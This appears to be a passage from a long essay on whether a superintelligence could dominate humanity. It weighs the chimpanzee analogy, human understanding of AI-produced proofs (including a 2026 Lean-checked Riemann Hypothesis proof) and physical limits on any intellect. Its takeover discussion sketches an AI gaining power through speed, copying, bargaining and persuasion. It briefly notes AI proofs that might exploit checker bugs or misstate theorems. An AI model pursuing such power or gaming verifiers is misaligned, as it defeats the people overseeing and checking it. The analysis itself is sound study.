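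*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls the rest, and finds no general pattern. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, but they don't control what happens to leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. A comment on the post quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman probably exaggerates, given what people could do before farming, but early humans were far from being able to decide whether chimpanzees survived as a species.

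| Pair | More intelligent | Does it control the other's future? |
|---|---|---|
| People today and chimpanzees | People | Yes |
| People 150,000 years ago and chimpanzees | Probably people | Probably not |
| Chimpanzees and leopards | Chimpanzees | No |

Only one of the three pairs has a yes in the last column, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. That pair also differs in population, weapons and accumulated knowledge, so it can't show that intelligence alone was responsible.

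The usual answer is that intelligence brings great power only above a threshold. Commenters on the post suggest several candidates for this threshold, including the ability to accumulate knowledge, weapons better than any animal's claws, and the combination of shelter and stored food. Chimpanzees don't rule leopards because they are below the threshold, while modern people are above it. But people and AI would both be above it, so a superintelligence could dominate us in the same way only if there were another threshold between us and it. The post calls this an open question and finds no reason to be, say, 90% confident that one exists.

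A better answer is that one group can gain a large advantage over another without a new leap comparable to language. Many conflicts in human history were between groups that could all accumulate knowledge but had accumulated different amounts. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 Spanish soldiers captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of thousands nearby. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, and they benefited from surprise, a recent civil war and probably an epidemic. They were not a more intelligent kind of human, but a few centuries of separate development in some technologies mattered a great deal.

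On this account, a superintelligence would gain power if it could turn better thinking into better technology much faster than people could. Speed and the ability to be copied might be enough. One commenter on the post notes that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while a trained AI can be copied and running within minutes. Another imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few of those days, the world would have changed too much to follow. People might be in much the same position if they faced AI systems that worked thirty times as fast.

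This answer makes the danger easier to believe, but it replaces the comparison with chimpanzees with a more specific claim about technology. Brock (2026) asks for this kind of claim in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. He quotes Bostrom, who said in a 2015 radio interview that machines more intelligent than people "could be very powerful relative to us". Brock objects that the fate of gorillas helps listeners picture helplessness but doesn't explain what the machine could do, or how its abilities would give it power over people who might resist.

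In 2013, Yudkowsky described how an AI might build molecular factories. It would work out how to predict the shapes of proteins, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and use the results to build the factories. He also suggested that if protein shapes could be predicted by thought alone, advanced molecular technology would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most proteins well since 2020, and no such factories have followed. This is limited evidence that one breakthrough doesn't lead straight to the next, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and Yudkowsky had in mind a general AI that would pursue every later step itself.

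People would also start from a much stronger position than chimpanzees did. They own the data centres and power stations that AI runs on, and they could use other AI systems to defend themselves. A superintelligence that depended on people for electricity, repairs or money would have to bargain with them, at least at first. The more intelligent side doesn't always win at bargaining. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel will beat a more intelligent opponent who wants to survive. But a superintelligence could use the same tactic, and it would have less reason to bargain once it could maintain its own machines.

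An AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies to a writer named Kelly, who considers "smarter than a human" meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell argues that by this reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory, and that this is "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because we allow it. The claim about memory is doubtful, since people who practised the task used to test chimpanzees matched the best chimpanzee, but Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on it. Chimpanzees are also much stronger than people and better at climbing, and neither advantage protects them from guns and chainsaws. An AI with the uneven abilities of current systems could likewise become dangerous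 if it was far enough ahead in the abilities that decide conflicts.

Musk's suggestion that AI might ignore us is not very comforting either. Most people have never wished chimpanzees harm, yet the species is endangered, largely because people hunt chimpanzees and clear their forests for farms, timber and mines. Indifference protects the weaker side only while the stronger side doesn't want the same land or resources.

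Russell emphasises that people decide whether and how to build AI, whereas gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved. He calls for a fundamental change in how engineers design AI systems, which would be pointless if the gorilla problem showed that human helplessness was inevitable.

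## Universality and the limits of human understanding

The chimpanzee comparison is about understanding as well as power. Nobody can explain to a chimpanzee why its forest is disappearing, and the strong reading implies that some of a superintelligence's thoughts would be just as far beyond people. One reply is that human minds are *universal*, meaning that with enough time and something to write on, they can work out or understand anything that any mind can. If so, a superintelligence might think much faster than people and know far more, but it could never have a thought that people could not eventually follow.

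### Carrying out a computation and understanding it

Universality can mean two things, and one is much better established than the other. *Computational universality* is the claim that a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation a computer can. Alan Turing based his 1936 theory of computing machines on a human clerk doing sums by hand. Everything a computer does breaks down into simple steps, such as reading a symbol and replacing it with another, all of which a person can do.

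*Explanatory universality* is the claim that a person can understand any explanation that any mind can. The physicist David Deutsch defends it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers".

A thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle shows that a person can carry out a program's steps without understanding its output. In 1980, Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of them. Searle used the story to argue that computers don't understand anything either. Many critics replied that the whole system of person, rules and paper does understand Chinese, but both sides agree that the person doesn't. If the rules were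 a superintelligence's program, the person could produce every one of its answers without knowing what any of them was about.

Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument for explanatory universality. He argues that if people lack only speed or memory, they can build machines to supply both. Any deeper barrier, he says, would mean that part of the world has no explanation, a view he likens to belief in the supernatural. But something people can't understand could still have an explanation that other minds could grasp, just as tides have an explanation that chimpanzees can't understand.

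Turing's proof of computational universality, that a single machine can run any other machine's program, depends on exact definitions. Nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove anything similar about understanding.

It is also unclear which people the universality claim covers. Many adults never master algebra despite years of lessons. If they couldn't learn quantum physics even with unlimited time and good teachers, the threshold for universality falls somewhere within the human population. In that case, it would be a strange coincidence if the threshold lay just below the most intelligent people alive, leaving nothing they couldn't understand. Defenders of universality usually say that slow learners lack time, interest or teaching. That may be true of many of them, but it is hard to test because nobody has unlimited time to learn.

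### The cost of thinking on paper

Computational universality does not account for how long a computation takes. At one step per second without a break, 10¹⁵ steps would take about 32 million years.

| Who does the work | Steps per second | Time for 10¹⁵ steps |
|---|---|---|
| One person with paper | 1 | 32 million years |
| Everyone alive, if the work divides perfectly | 8 billion | 35 hours |
| One ordinary processor core | about 1 billion | 12 days |
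| One high-end AI chip | about 10¹⁵ | 1 second |

For a modern AI system, 10¹⁵ steps is very little. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in its network) for each token it produces. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore perform 10¹⁵ operations in about 500 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Searle's clerk, doing one operation per second, would need 32 million years to answer one letter this way. Even with one mistake per million steps, the clerk would make a billion mistakes.

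People can use a computer instead of paper to avoid the labor of working by hand, but they then understand even less of the computation than the clerk, who at least saw each step. If the computer is running the superintelligence itself, the claim that people can do it too becomes true by definition, as it did when Narayanan and Kapoor counted AI among people's tools.

### Whether quality is only speed and memory

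Computational universality suggests that quality superintelligence may in one sense reduce to speed and memory, although Bostrom treats it as a different form from speed superintelligence. If a quality superintelligence is a program, then an emulation of an ordinary person, running fast enough and with enough storage, could carry out that program by hand and give the same answers just as quickly.

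Bostrom accepts something similar. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises the chapter, the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks they are good at themselves, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. But the fast emulation in this example would be like the person in Searle's room, matching the superintelligence's performance without having its insights. The reduction therefore works for Bostrom's definition, which is about performance, but leaves open whether there are thoughts that an ordinary mind can't have at any speed.

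A superintelligence that was superior only in speed, memory and accuracy could still far outperform people. If an argument has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it correctly less than 1% of the time. A machine that makes one mistake in 100,000 steps will succeed about 99.5% of the time. People can still complete long arguments by checking their work, but each check takes time. Speed alone would matter a great deal to patients if a machine could find in a week a cure that would take people 500 years.

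More memory may also make new kinds of thought possible, as Cantlon and Piantadosi argue it did for human ancestors. Writing on paper only partly makes up for limited memory, because people still have to read the information back a little at a time. Similarly, someone who looks at a large portrait through a pinhole can examine every part and still not recognise the face.

People often get around this limit by grouping many details under one concept, such as "eyebrow" or "inflation", and then thinking about the concepts. Explanatory universality is plausible to the extent that this always works. Grouping would fail for an idea whose parts were so interdependent that no group of them made sense separately. Nobody has a clear example of such an idea, though people would probably have trouble recognising one.

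Defenders of universality point out that chimpanzees will never build a rocket, whereas nobody has named a useful thing that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could. This resembles the objection that the step from apes to people was a one-time gain, and it is a fair point against the claim that some abilities would be *permanently* beyond people. But the things people know they can't do are a poor guide to what is possible, since nobody in the year 1000 could have named quantum computing as one of them.

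### Abstract theory and cognitive closure

The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Ramez Naam have argued that abstract theory lets people understand minds far above their own. For example, economics predicts that agents who can gain from trade will tend to trade, however clever they are, and the laws of thermodynamics limit every mind that runs on matter.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is a good test of the argument. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI could obey a pointless rule forever, so they understood a mistake that AIXI itself could never notice. As far as anyone knows, chimpanzees have no general theories about people, so it is misleading here to compare the gap between chimpanzees and humans with the gap between humans and a superintelligence.

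An ordinary chess player who knows about ratings can be almost certain of losing to a top program but can't say how, because anyone who could reliably predict the program's moves could play just as well by making them. People may similarly use theory to work out what a superintelligence is trying to do and what it can't do, but still not see why it chose one plan over another. That would be enough for some purposes, such as ruling out a perpetual motion machine, but not for deciding whether a particular plan is safe.

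The philosopher Colin McGinn is less optimistic. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of it. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, and people can grasp some things that monkeys can't, so he saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything.

McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. People have access to their experience only through introspection and to their neurons only through observation of the brain. He argued that neither source can supply a concept that joins the two. He thought an entirely natural explanation exists, and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

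People can sometimes understand a subject even when they lack the relevant mental faculty. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, for example. But a line has 2 ends, a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, so it is easy to work out that the four-dimensional version has 16, and mathematicians have proved far more difficult things about such shapes. McGinn could reply that geometric concepts extend naturally from three dimensions to four, and that nothing similar leads from neurons to experience.

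His own example is harder to judge. People have failed to explain consciousness for centuries, as closure predicts, but they would also fail if the problem were merely very hard. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, resisted every attempt from 1859 until it was proved in November 2026.

Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that animals fail to understand the questions themselves, not just the answers, and so are never puzzled. People can at least state the problem of consciousness. This difference is real but offers limited reassurance. Being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer, and if there were questions that people couldn't even ask, they wouldn't notice them.

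Closure would be easier to detect if another mind already had the answer and tried to teach it to people. If people kept failing to understand it despite good teaching, that would be much stronger evidence of closure than their failure to discover it alone. Researchers have begun to run such experiments with machines that are superhuman in one domain.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

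AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far better than people at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that people didn't already have, and then teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in AlphaZero's network that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human play. They then collected positions that illustrated each concept especially well. Four grandmasters chose moves in some of these positions, studied what AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge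 goes beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp".

The experiment is encouraging because the grandmasters had little left to learn from other people, and they improved even though the teaching method was fairly poor. They saw moves and had to work out the idea behind them. But four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. A better score also doesn't prove that the players understood the concept as AlphaZero represents it. They may have learned to recognise a type of position, or found a human idea that leads to the same moves.

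The main limitation is the selection of concepts. The researchers kept those that another network could learn from examples, so the result shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable but is little evidence about the rest. To estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, researchers would have to choose concepts at random from all those that affect its play, including ones that are hard to teach.

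Some winning chess moves may have no explanation that anyone could teach. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of these the win takes more than 500 moves. Strong players can see no plan behind many of the moves. If the only reason a move works is that it works against every reply, a superintelligence could do the calculation faster but couldn't explain the move either. When people can't understand a machine's choice, it therefore doesn't always mean that the machine understands something they don't.

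### Checking a proof without following it

Mathematics is a harder test of human understanding than chess. *Checking* a proof means confirming that every step is valid, *following* it means seeing why the result is true, and *discovering* it means finding it in the first place. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check this by long multiplication, but the multiplication doesn't show how Cole found the factors, which he said took him "three years of Sundays".

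Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that for most of history, people could check a proof only by following it. Computers now let them check a proof without following it. Lean, the most popular software for this purpose among mathematicians, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the basic rules of logic. Translating a proof into a language that such software can check used to be extremely slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. This year Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

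Even so, a person has to do part of the checking. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposes four questions about any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
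4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's own checker?

Software can answer most of this, but the first question requires someone who understands the theorem. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Such mistakes are harder to spot in large theorems. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He also found that about 38 of the 290 Lean files that accompanied OpenAI's October papers didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said they did.

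The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed all four tests within a day. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been proven unable to accept a false one. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result and looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

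In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts theorems that Lean has verified but doesn't count himself as *knowing* they are true until he has studied them. He describes belief in such results as "basically an appeal to authority". By this standard, mathematicians know few of the theorems they use, because they take most results outside their own specialty on trust. The new situation is that, for a short time, possibly nobody had followed the whole proof.

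### From 17 million lines to six pages

That apparently included Alpöge. He had chosen the approach, but Claude worked out later parts of the argument, and he warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

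A person who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to read the original 17 million lines, but only five weeks to read the shortened version of 76,000 lines. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that he expected most of the material to be unnecessary. The real figure was about 60,000 pages. Much of the original length turned out to be untidiness, so it was poor evidence that the ideas were too deep for people.

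Explanations soon followed. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes mathematician Michael Rubinstein's 15-step account of the basic argument. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These two properties conflict. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 can only be zero. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and also summarizes it under three headings: arithmetic gives a bound on certain sums over primes, analysis turns the bound into a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a symmetry of the function forces the zeros onto the predicted line.

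On December 2, twelve days after the announcement, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that the note omits most of the computational detail to show the central mechanism. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had expected the ideas to take years to distil. He may still be right about the details, because an outline can show how the parts fit together without showing why each part is true. Two much longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are meant to supply every step. AI helped substantially with both, and no independent reviewer has yet checked either in full.

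This is evidence against cognitive closure, at least for this proof. The ideas were new and came largely from a machine, yet specialists could state the main ones within two weeks. But people needed AI for much of the shortening and explaining, so they didn't reach this understanding unaided. Readers may also follow the wrong argument if a machine's explanation differs from its proof. That seems to have happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Readers therefore couldn't rely on the paper to understand why the code was correct. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

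People have understood some of the new results much better than others. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), ranks three AI-assisted proofs from November 20 by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about fluid flow came first and the Riemann proof last. Henry Yuen had worked on a problem in quantum computing that an OpenAI model then solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct but needs time to digest it. The proof starts where his own 2016 paper stopped and continues with techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields probably collectively know. Nothing in his description suggests that the proof required a thought no human could have. The model's advantage seems to have been breadth of knowledge, and Yuen can make up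 for it by learning the techniques or asking people who know them.

### Discovery and the pace of understanding

People have fallen further behind in discovering proofs than in following them. An idea can be very hard to think of but fairly easy to accept once someone has pointed it out. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he led Claude to a promising analogy with a simpler problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me". The proof uses a chain of mathematical transformations, and one decisive step was Claude's suggestion to use a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this choice to astonish other mathematicians, but added that in hindsight it could hardly have been anything else.

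A superintelligence could be far ahead of people at discovery even if explanatory universality is true. Deutsch's claim covers what people can understand once they have an explanation, not whether they could find it themselves in a reasonable time.

Proofs are also unusually easy to explain, because a proof must consist of explicit steps that a patient reader can work through. A machine's judgment that a drug will be safe or that a rival will back down may instead depend on thousands of weak clues. Even if the machine listed them all, the reader would still have to trust how it had weighed them. Success in understanding proofs is therefore limited evidence of how well people would understand a superintelligence in medicine or politics.

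Even in mathematics, people may run out of time to understand new results before they reach the limits of their ability. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be the main bottleneck. OpenAI said that its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result in its October release. If a specialist needed a month to digest each of the 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take 60 years of specialist work. A few hundred mathematicians could divide that work and finish within months, but if a machine were a thousand times more productive, each release would take tens of thousands of years of specialist work. People might then be able to follow any result they chose but have time for only a small fraction of them.

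## The room above human ability

A superintelligence could be far better than people at finding proofs and still be unable to improve on a perfect game of noughts and crosses. How far it could surpass people in any domain depends on the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Yudkowsky's diagram, which puts Einstein near the left end of a very long line, implies that this gap is vast. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why it may be small in a particular domain. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even an unlimited intellect would do it badly.

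### Chess ratings and perfect play

Chess offers unusually good measurements, because federations have rated players for decades on a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The rating predicts a player's average score per game, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, gives the formula for player A against player B:

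expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. If A is rated 700 points below the opponent, the exponent is 700 ÷ 400, or 1.75. Since 10^1.75 is about 56, A's expected score is 1 ÷ 57, or about 1.7% of the available points. Over 100 games, that is equivalent to three or four draws and no wins.

Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that, at least in chess, the human range is wider than the space above it. A beginner starts at about 300, Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882, and Vinding puts perfect play at about 3600. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% in games between them. There are nearly 13 such 200-point steps from the beginner to Carlsen, and fewer than four from Carlsen to perfect play.

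Chess programs have already passed a rating of 3600, though on their own rating lists. The table includes two lists from *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) for chess variants that start with shuffled pieces.

| Player or estimate | Rating |
|---|---|
| Carlsen's highest rating | 2882 |
| Vinding's estimate for perfect play | about 3600 |
| Stockfish, standard chess | about 3650 |
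| Stockfish 18, Chess324 variant | 3829 |
| Stockfish 18, Fischer random variant | 4093 |

The same version of Stockfish is rated 264 points higher on one list than on another, so a rating depends heavily on the game and the opponents. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a chess program, warns that ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and that people and programs had played too few official games against each other to link the two pools. Haworth (2007) had already observed in *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!* that the programs' success made the comparison harder. The lists therefore can't prove that Stockfish has passed 3600 on the human scale, but they aren't evidence of a ceiling there either.

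Other estimates of the ceiling are no more certain. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses an estimate of roughly 4000 for a machine that almost never loses. Another method is to plot players' ratings against how closely their moves match a program's choices, then extend the line to a perfect match. But University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+* notes that a straight line stopped being the best fit once more games by weaker players became available, and a curve is much harder to extend reliably.

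Vinding's comparison holds for all these figures. Even if perfect play were rated 4100 on the human scale, it would be about 1,200 points above Carlsen, less than half the distance from a beginner to Carlsen. However, draws compress rating differences at the top of the scale. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the share of drawn games at up to 65–75% among elite players and 95% among top programs. A program that won 5% of its games against a rival and drew the rest would be rated only 17 points higher. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a program that could draw half its games against a perfect player would be rated at most about 190 points lower. A program's moves could therefore improve a great deal with little effect on its rating.

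### Playing without a piece

Handicap games reveal differences in skill that draws hide. Until recently, a knight was a lot for a program to give a grandmaster. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, gives the best earlier result in official matches of this kind as three wins, eight draws and ten losses, by the program Komodo Dragon. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, specifically to win from bad positions. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) report these results:

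| Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

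An extra rook is normally decisive between good players. In Jerusalem, Leela overcame it while moving quickly and playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. Accuracy measures how a player's moves compare with a strong program's choices. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90–92%. In the queen-for-knight challenge, several grandmasters failed and only Xiong came out ahead.

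More thinking time helped the human players a great deal. Leela's organisers estimate that at the slower speed, Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. If the knight estimate is right, then by the Elo formula a player rated 2800 would score about 76% of the points against Leela under those conditions. The estimate is rough, since Leela played only two games at knight odds in Jerusalem, but it suggests that the world's best player would still beat the best program in a slow game if the program started without a knight.

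Winning these games takes a different skill from perfect play. In a lost position every move loses against a perfect opponent, so a program that had only the correct result of each position would have no basis for choosing between moves. Leela does better by choosing positions in which people make mistakes. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) makes the same distinction for draughts (checkers). Programs have been able to play that game perfectly since 2007 but could still get better at beating imperfect opponents.

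Outside chess, how large a disadvantage greater intelligence can overcome probably also depends on how much time the other side has to check its decisions. A negotiator who has a month to consult experts is harder to trick than one who must answer in a minute.

### The width of the human range

If all people were close together on the scale, AI should go very quickly from the level of a poor performer to that of the best expert. Some argue that people are close together because human brains have almost identical designs. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, rejects this inference.

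Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard of rocket cars, one of which barely moves because its fuel tank is broken. A mechanic might get it to full speed in an afternoon, because almost all the design work for a fast car is already in it. An inventor whose first car has just reached the same crawl may need two centuries. Much of the variation in human intelligence may similarly come from harmful mutations. These would make people differ in intelligence whether better minds were easy or hard to design, so the similarity of human brains is weak evidence about how much work it takes to get from one level of ability to another.

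A reader objected that computers might improve quickly by becoming better examples of a single design. Grace replied that this would be strange, because developers would need to have a good design but only broken examples of it. Language models have since given the reader's idea some support. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, and it was much more capable. A sound design can still need far more computing power and data before its abilities appear.

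The history of AI provides more direct evidence. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates how long machines took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players. AI Impacts made similar estimates for draughts, Go, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs.

| Task | Period | Years to cross the human range |
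|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 to 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956–61 to 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | before 1987 to 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | to high professional level only | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

The chess figure ends in 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human rating, rather than in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Draughts programs surpassed people and then took 13 years to reach perfect play, less than half the time they had taken to cross the human range. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, by a writer who had once found the argument for a narrow range persuasive, calls Grace's evidence against it "overall very convincing".

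ImageNet may be an exception, though its human range is much less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner level from five people, who got between 74% and 89% of the images right. It took its expert level from the better of two people who had practised, who got 5.1% wrong. Nobody devotes a career to labelling photographs, and someone who did might be considerably better.

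Mathematics is a more recent case of fast progress. In early 2021, language models still failed most word problems written for schoolchildren. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In less than six years, AI went from below the level of a good pupil to results that no mathematician had achieved, although it still seems worse than experts at choosing which questions to pursue.

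This speed doesn't show that the human range is narrower in mathematics than in chess, because the resources behind AI now grow much faster than they did for chess. According to Vinding, the computing power behind chess programs grew a millionfold as they went from novice to champion over four decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold each year for the past decade. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes ten years. Machines could therefore cross even a wide human range quickly, with less warning than the decades chess took would suggest.

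### Limits on any intellect

Some limits apply to every possible mind, including those above the human range. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the laws of physics, the time experiments take and the limits of computation. They caution that such limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could achieve something specific, such as curing ageing. People are already close to some of these limits and very far from others.

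Physics limits how fast signals can travel and how little energy a computation can use. Light in an optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so even a superintelligence could not make a message cross the Atlantic more than about 1.5 times as fast along the same route. Physics leaves far more room to reduce the energy used in computing. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A current AI chip uses about 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation, more than 300 million times as much. Each operation involves many bits, so the true ratio is smaller, but still very large.

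Experiments run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first results of its main trial came in November. A machine that had designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of ten months. There is much more room for improvement in choosing what to test, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. A superintelligence that recognised most of the failures in advance would need far fewer trials, even if each still took years.

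Chaotic systems sharply limit how far ahead any intelligence can predict, because small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper, because 5¹² is about 244 million. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

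Weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, detailed forecasts do worse than historical averages, while *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts the limit at about two weeks. Forecasters with supercomputers are therefore fairly close to the limit for predicting the weather on a particular day. A superintelligence might still be much better at predicting averages, such as how wet next winter will be.

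A plan can also avoid depending on unpredictable events. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter argues that an AI asked to solve a problem would look for such a plan. Good pinball players do something similar when they trap the ball on a flipper, which makes its earlier bounces irrelevant. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate. Chaos would probably prevent exact control over what someone does, but a persuader could still gain a great deal by convincing half of all listeners instead of a tenth, without predicting any one person's thoughts.

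*Computational complexity* concerns problems that take too many steps to solve exactly. A driver can make 20 deliveries in more than 10¹⁸ orders, and each extra stop multiplies that number. Yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and other settlements that is provably less than 0.1% longer than the shortest possible, so no superintelligence could shorten it by more than that. Perfect play in chess is a harder case. The game has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions, and a machine examining 10¹⁵ a second would need more than 10²² years to examine them all.

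Genewein and colleagues note that such limits often apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate solutions can be very good. Some of the limits are also unproven. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, is the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among the work AI systems produced in 2026. If one of them is correct, some problems may be solvable faster than computer scientists had assumed.

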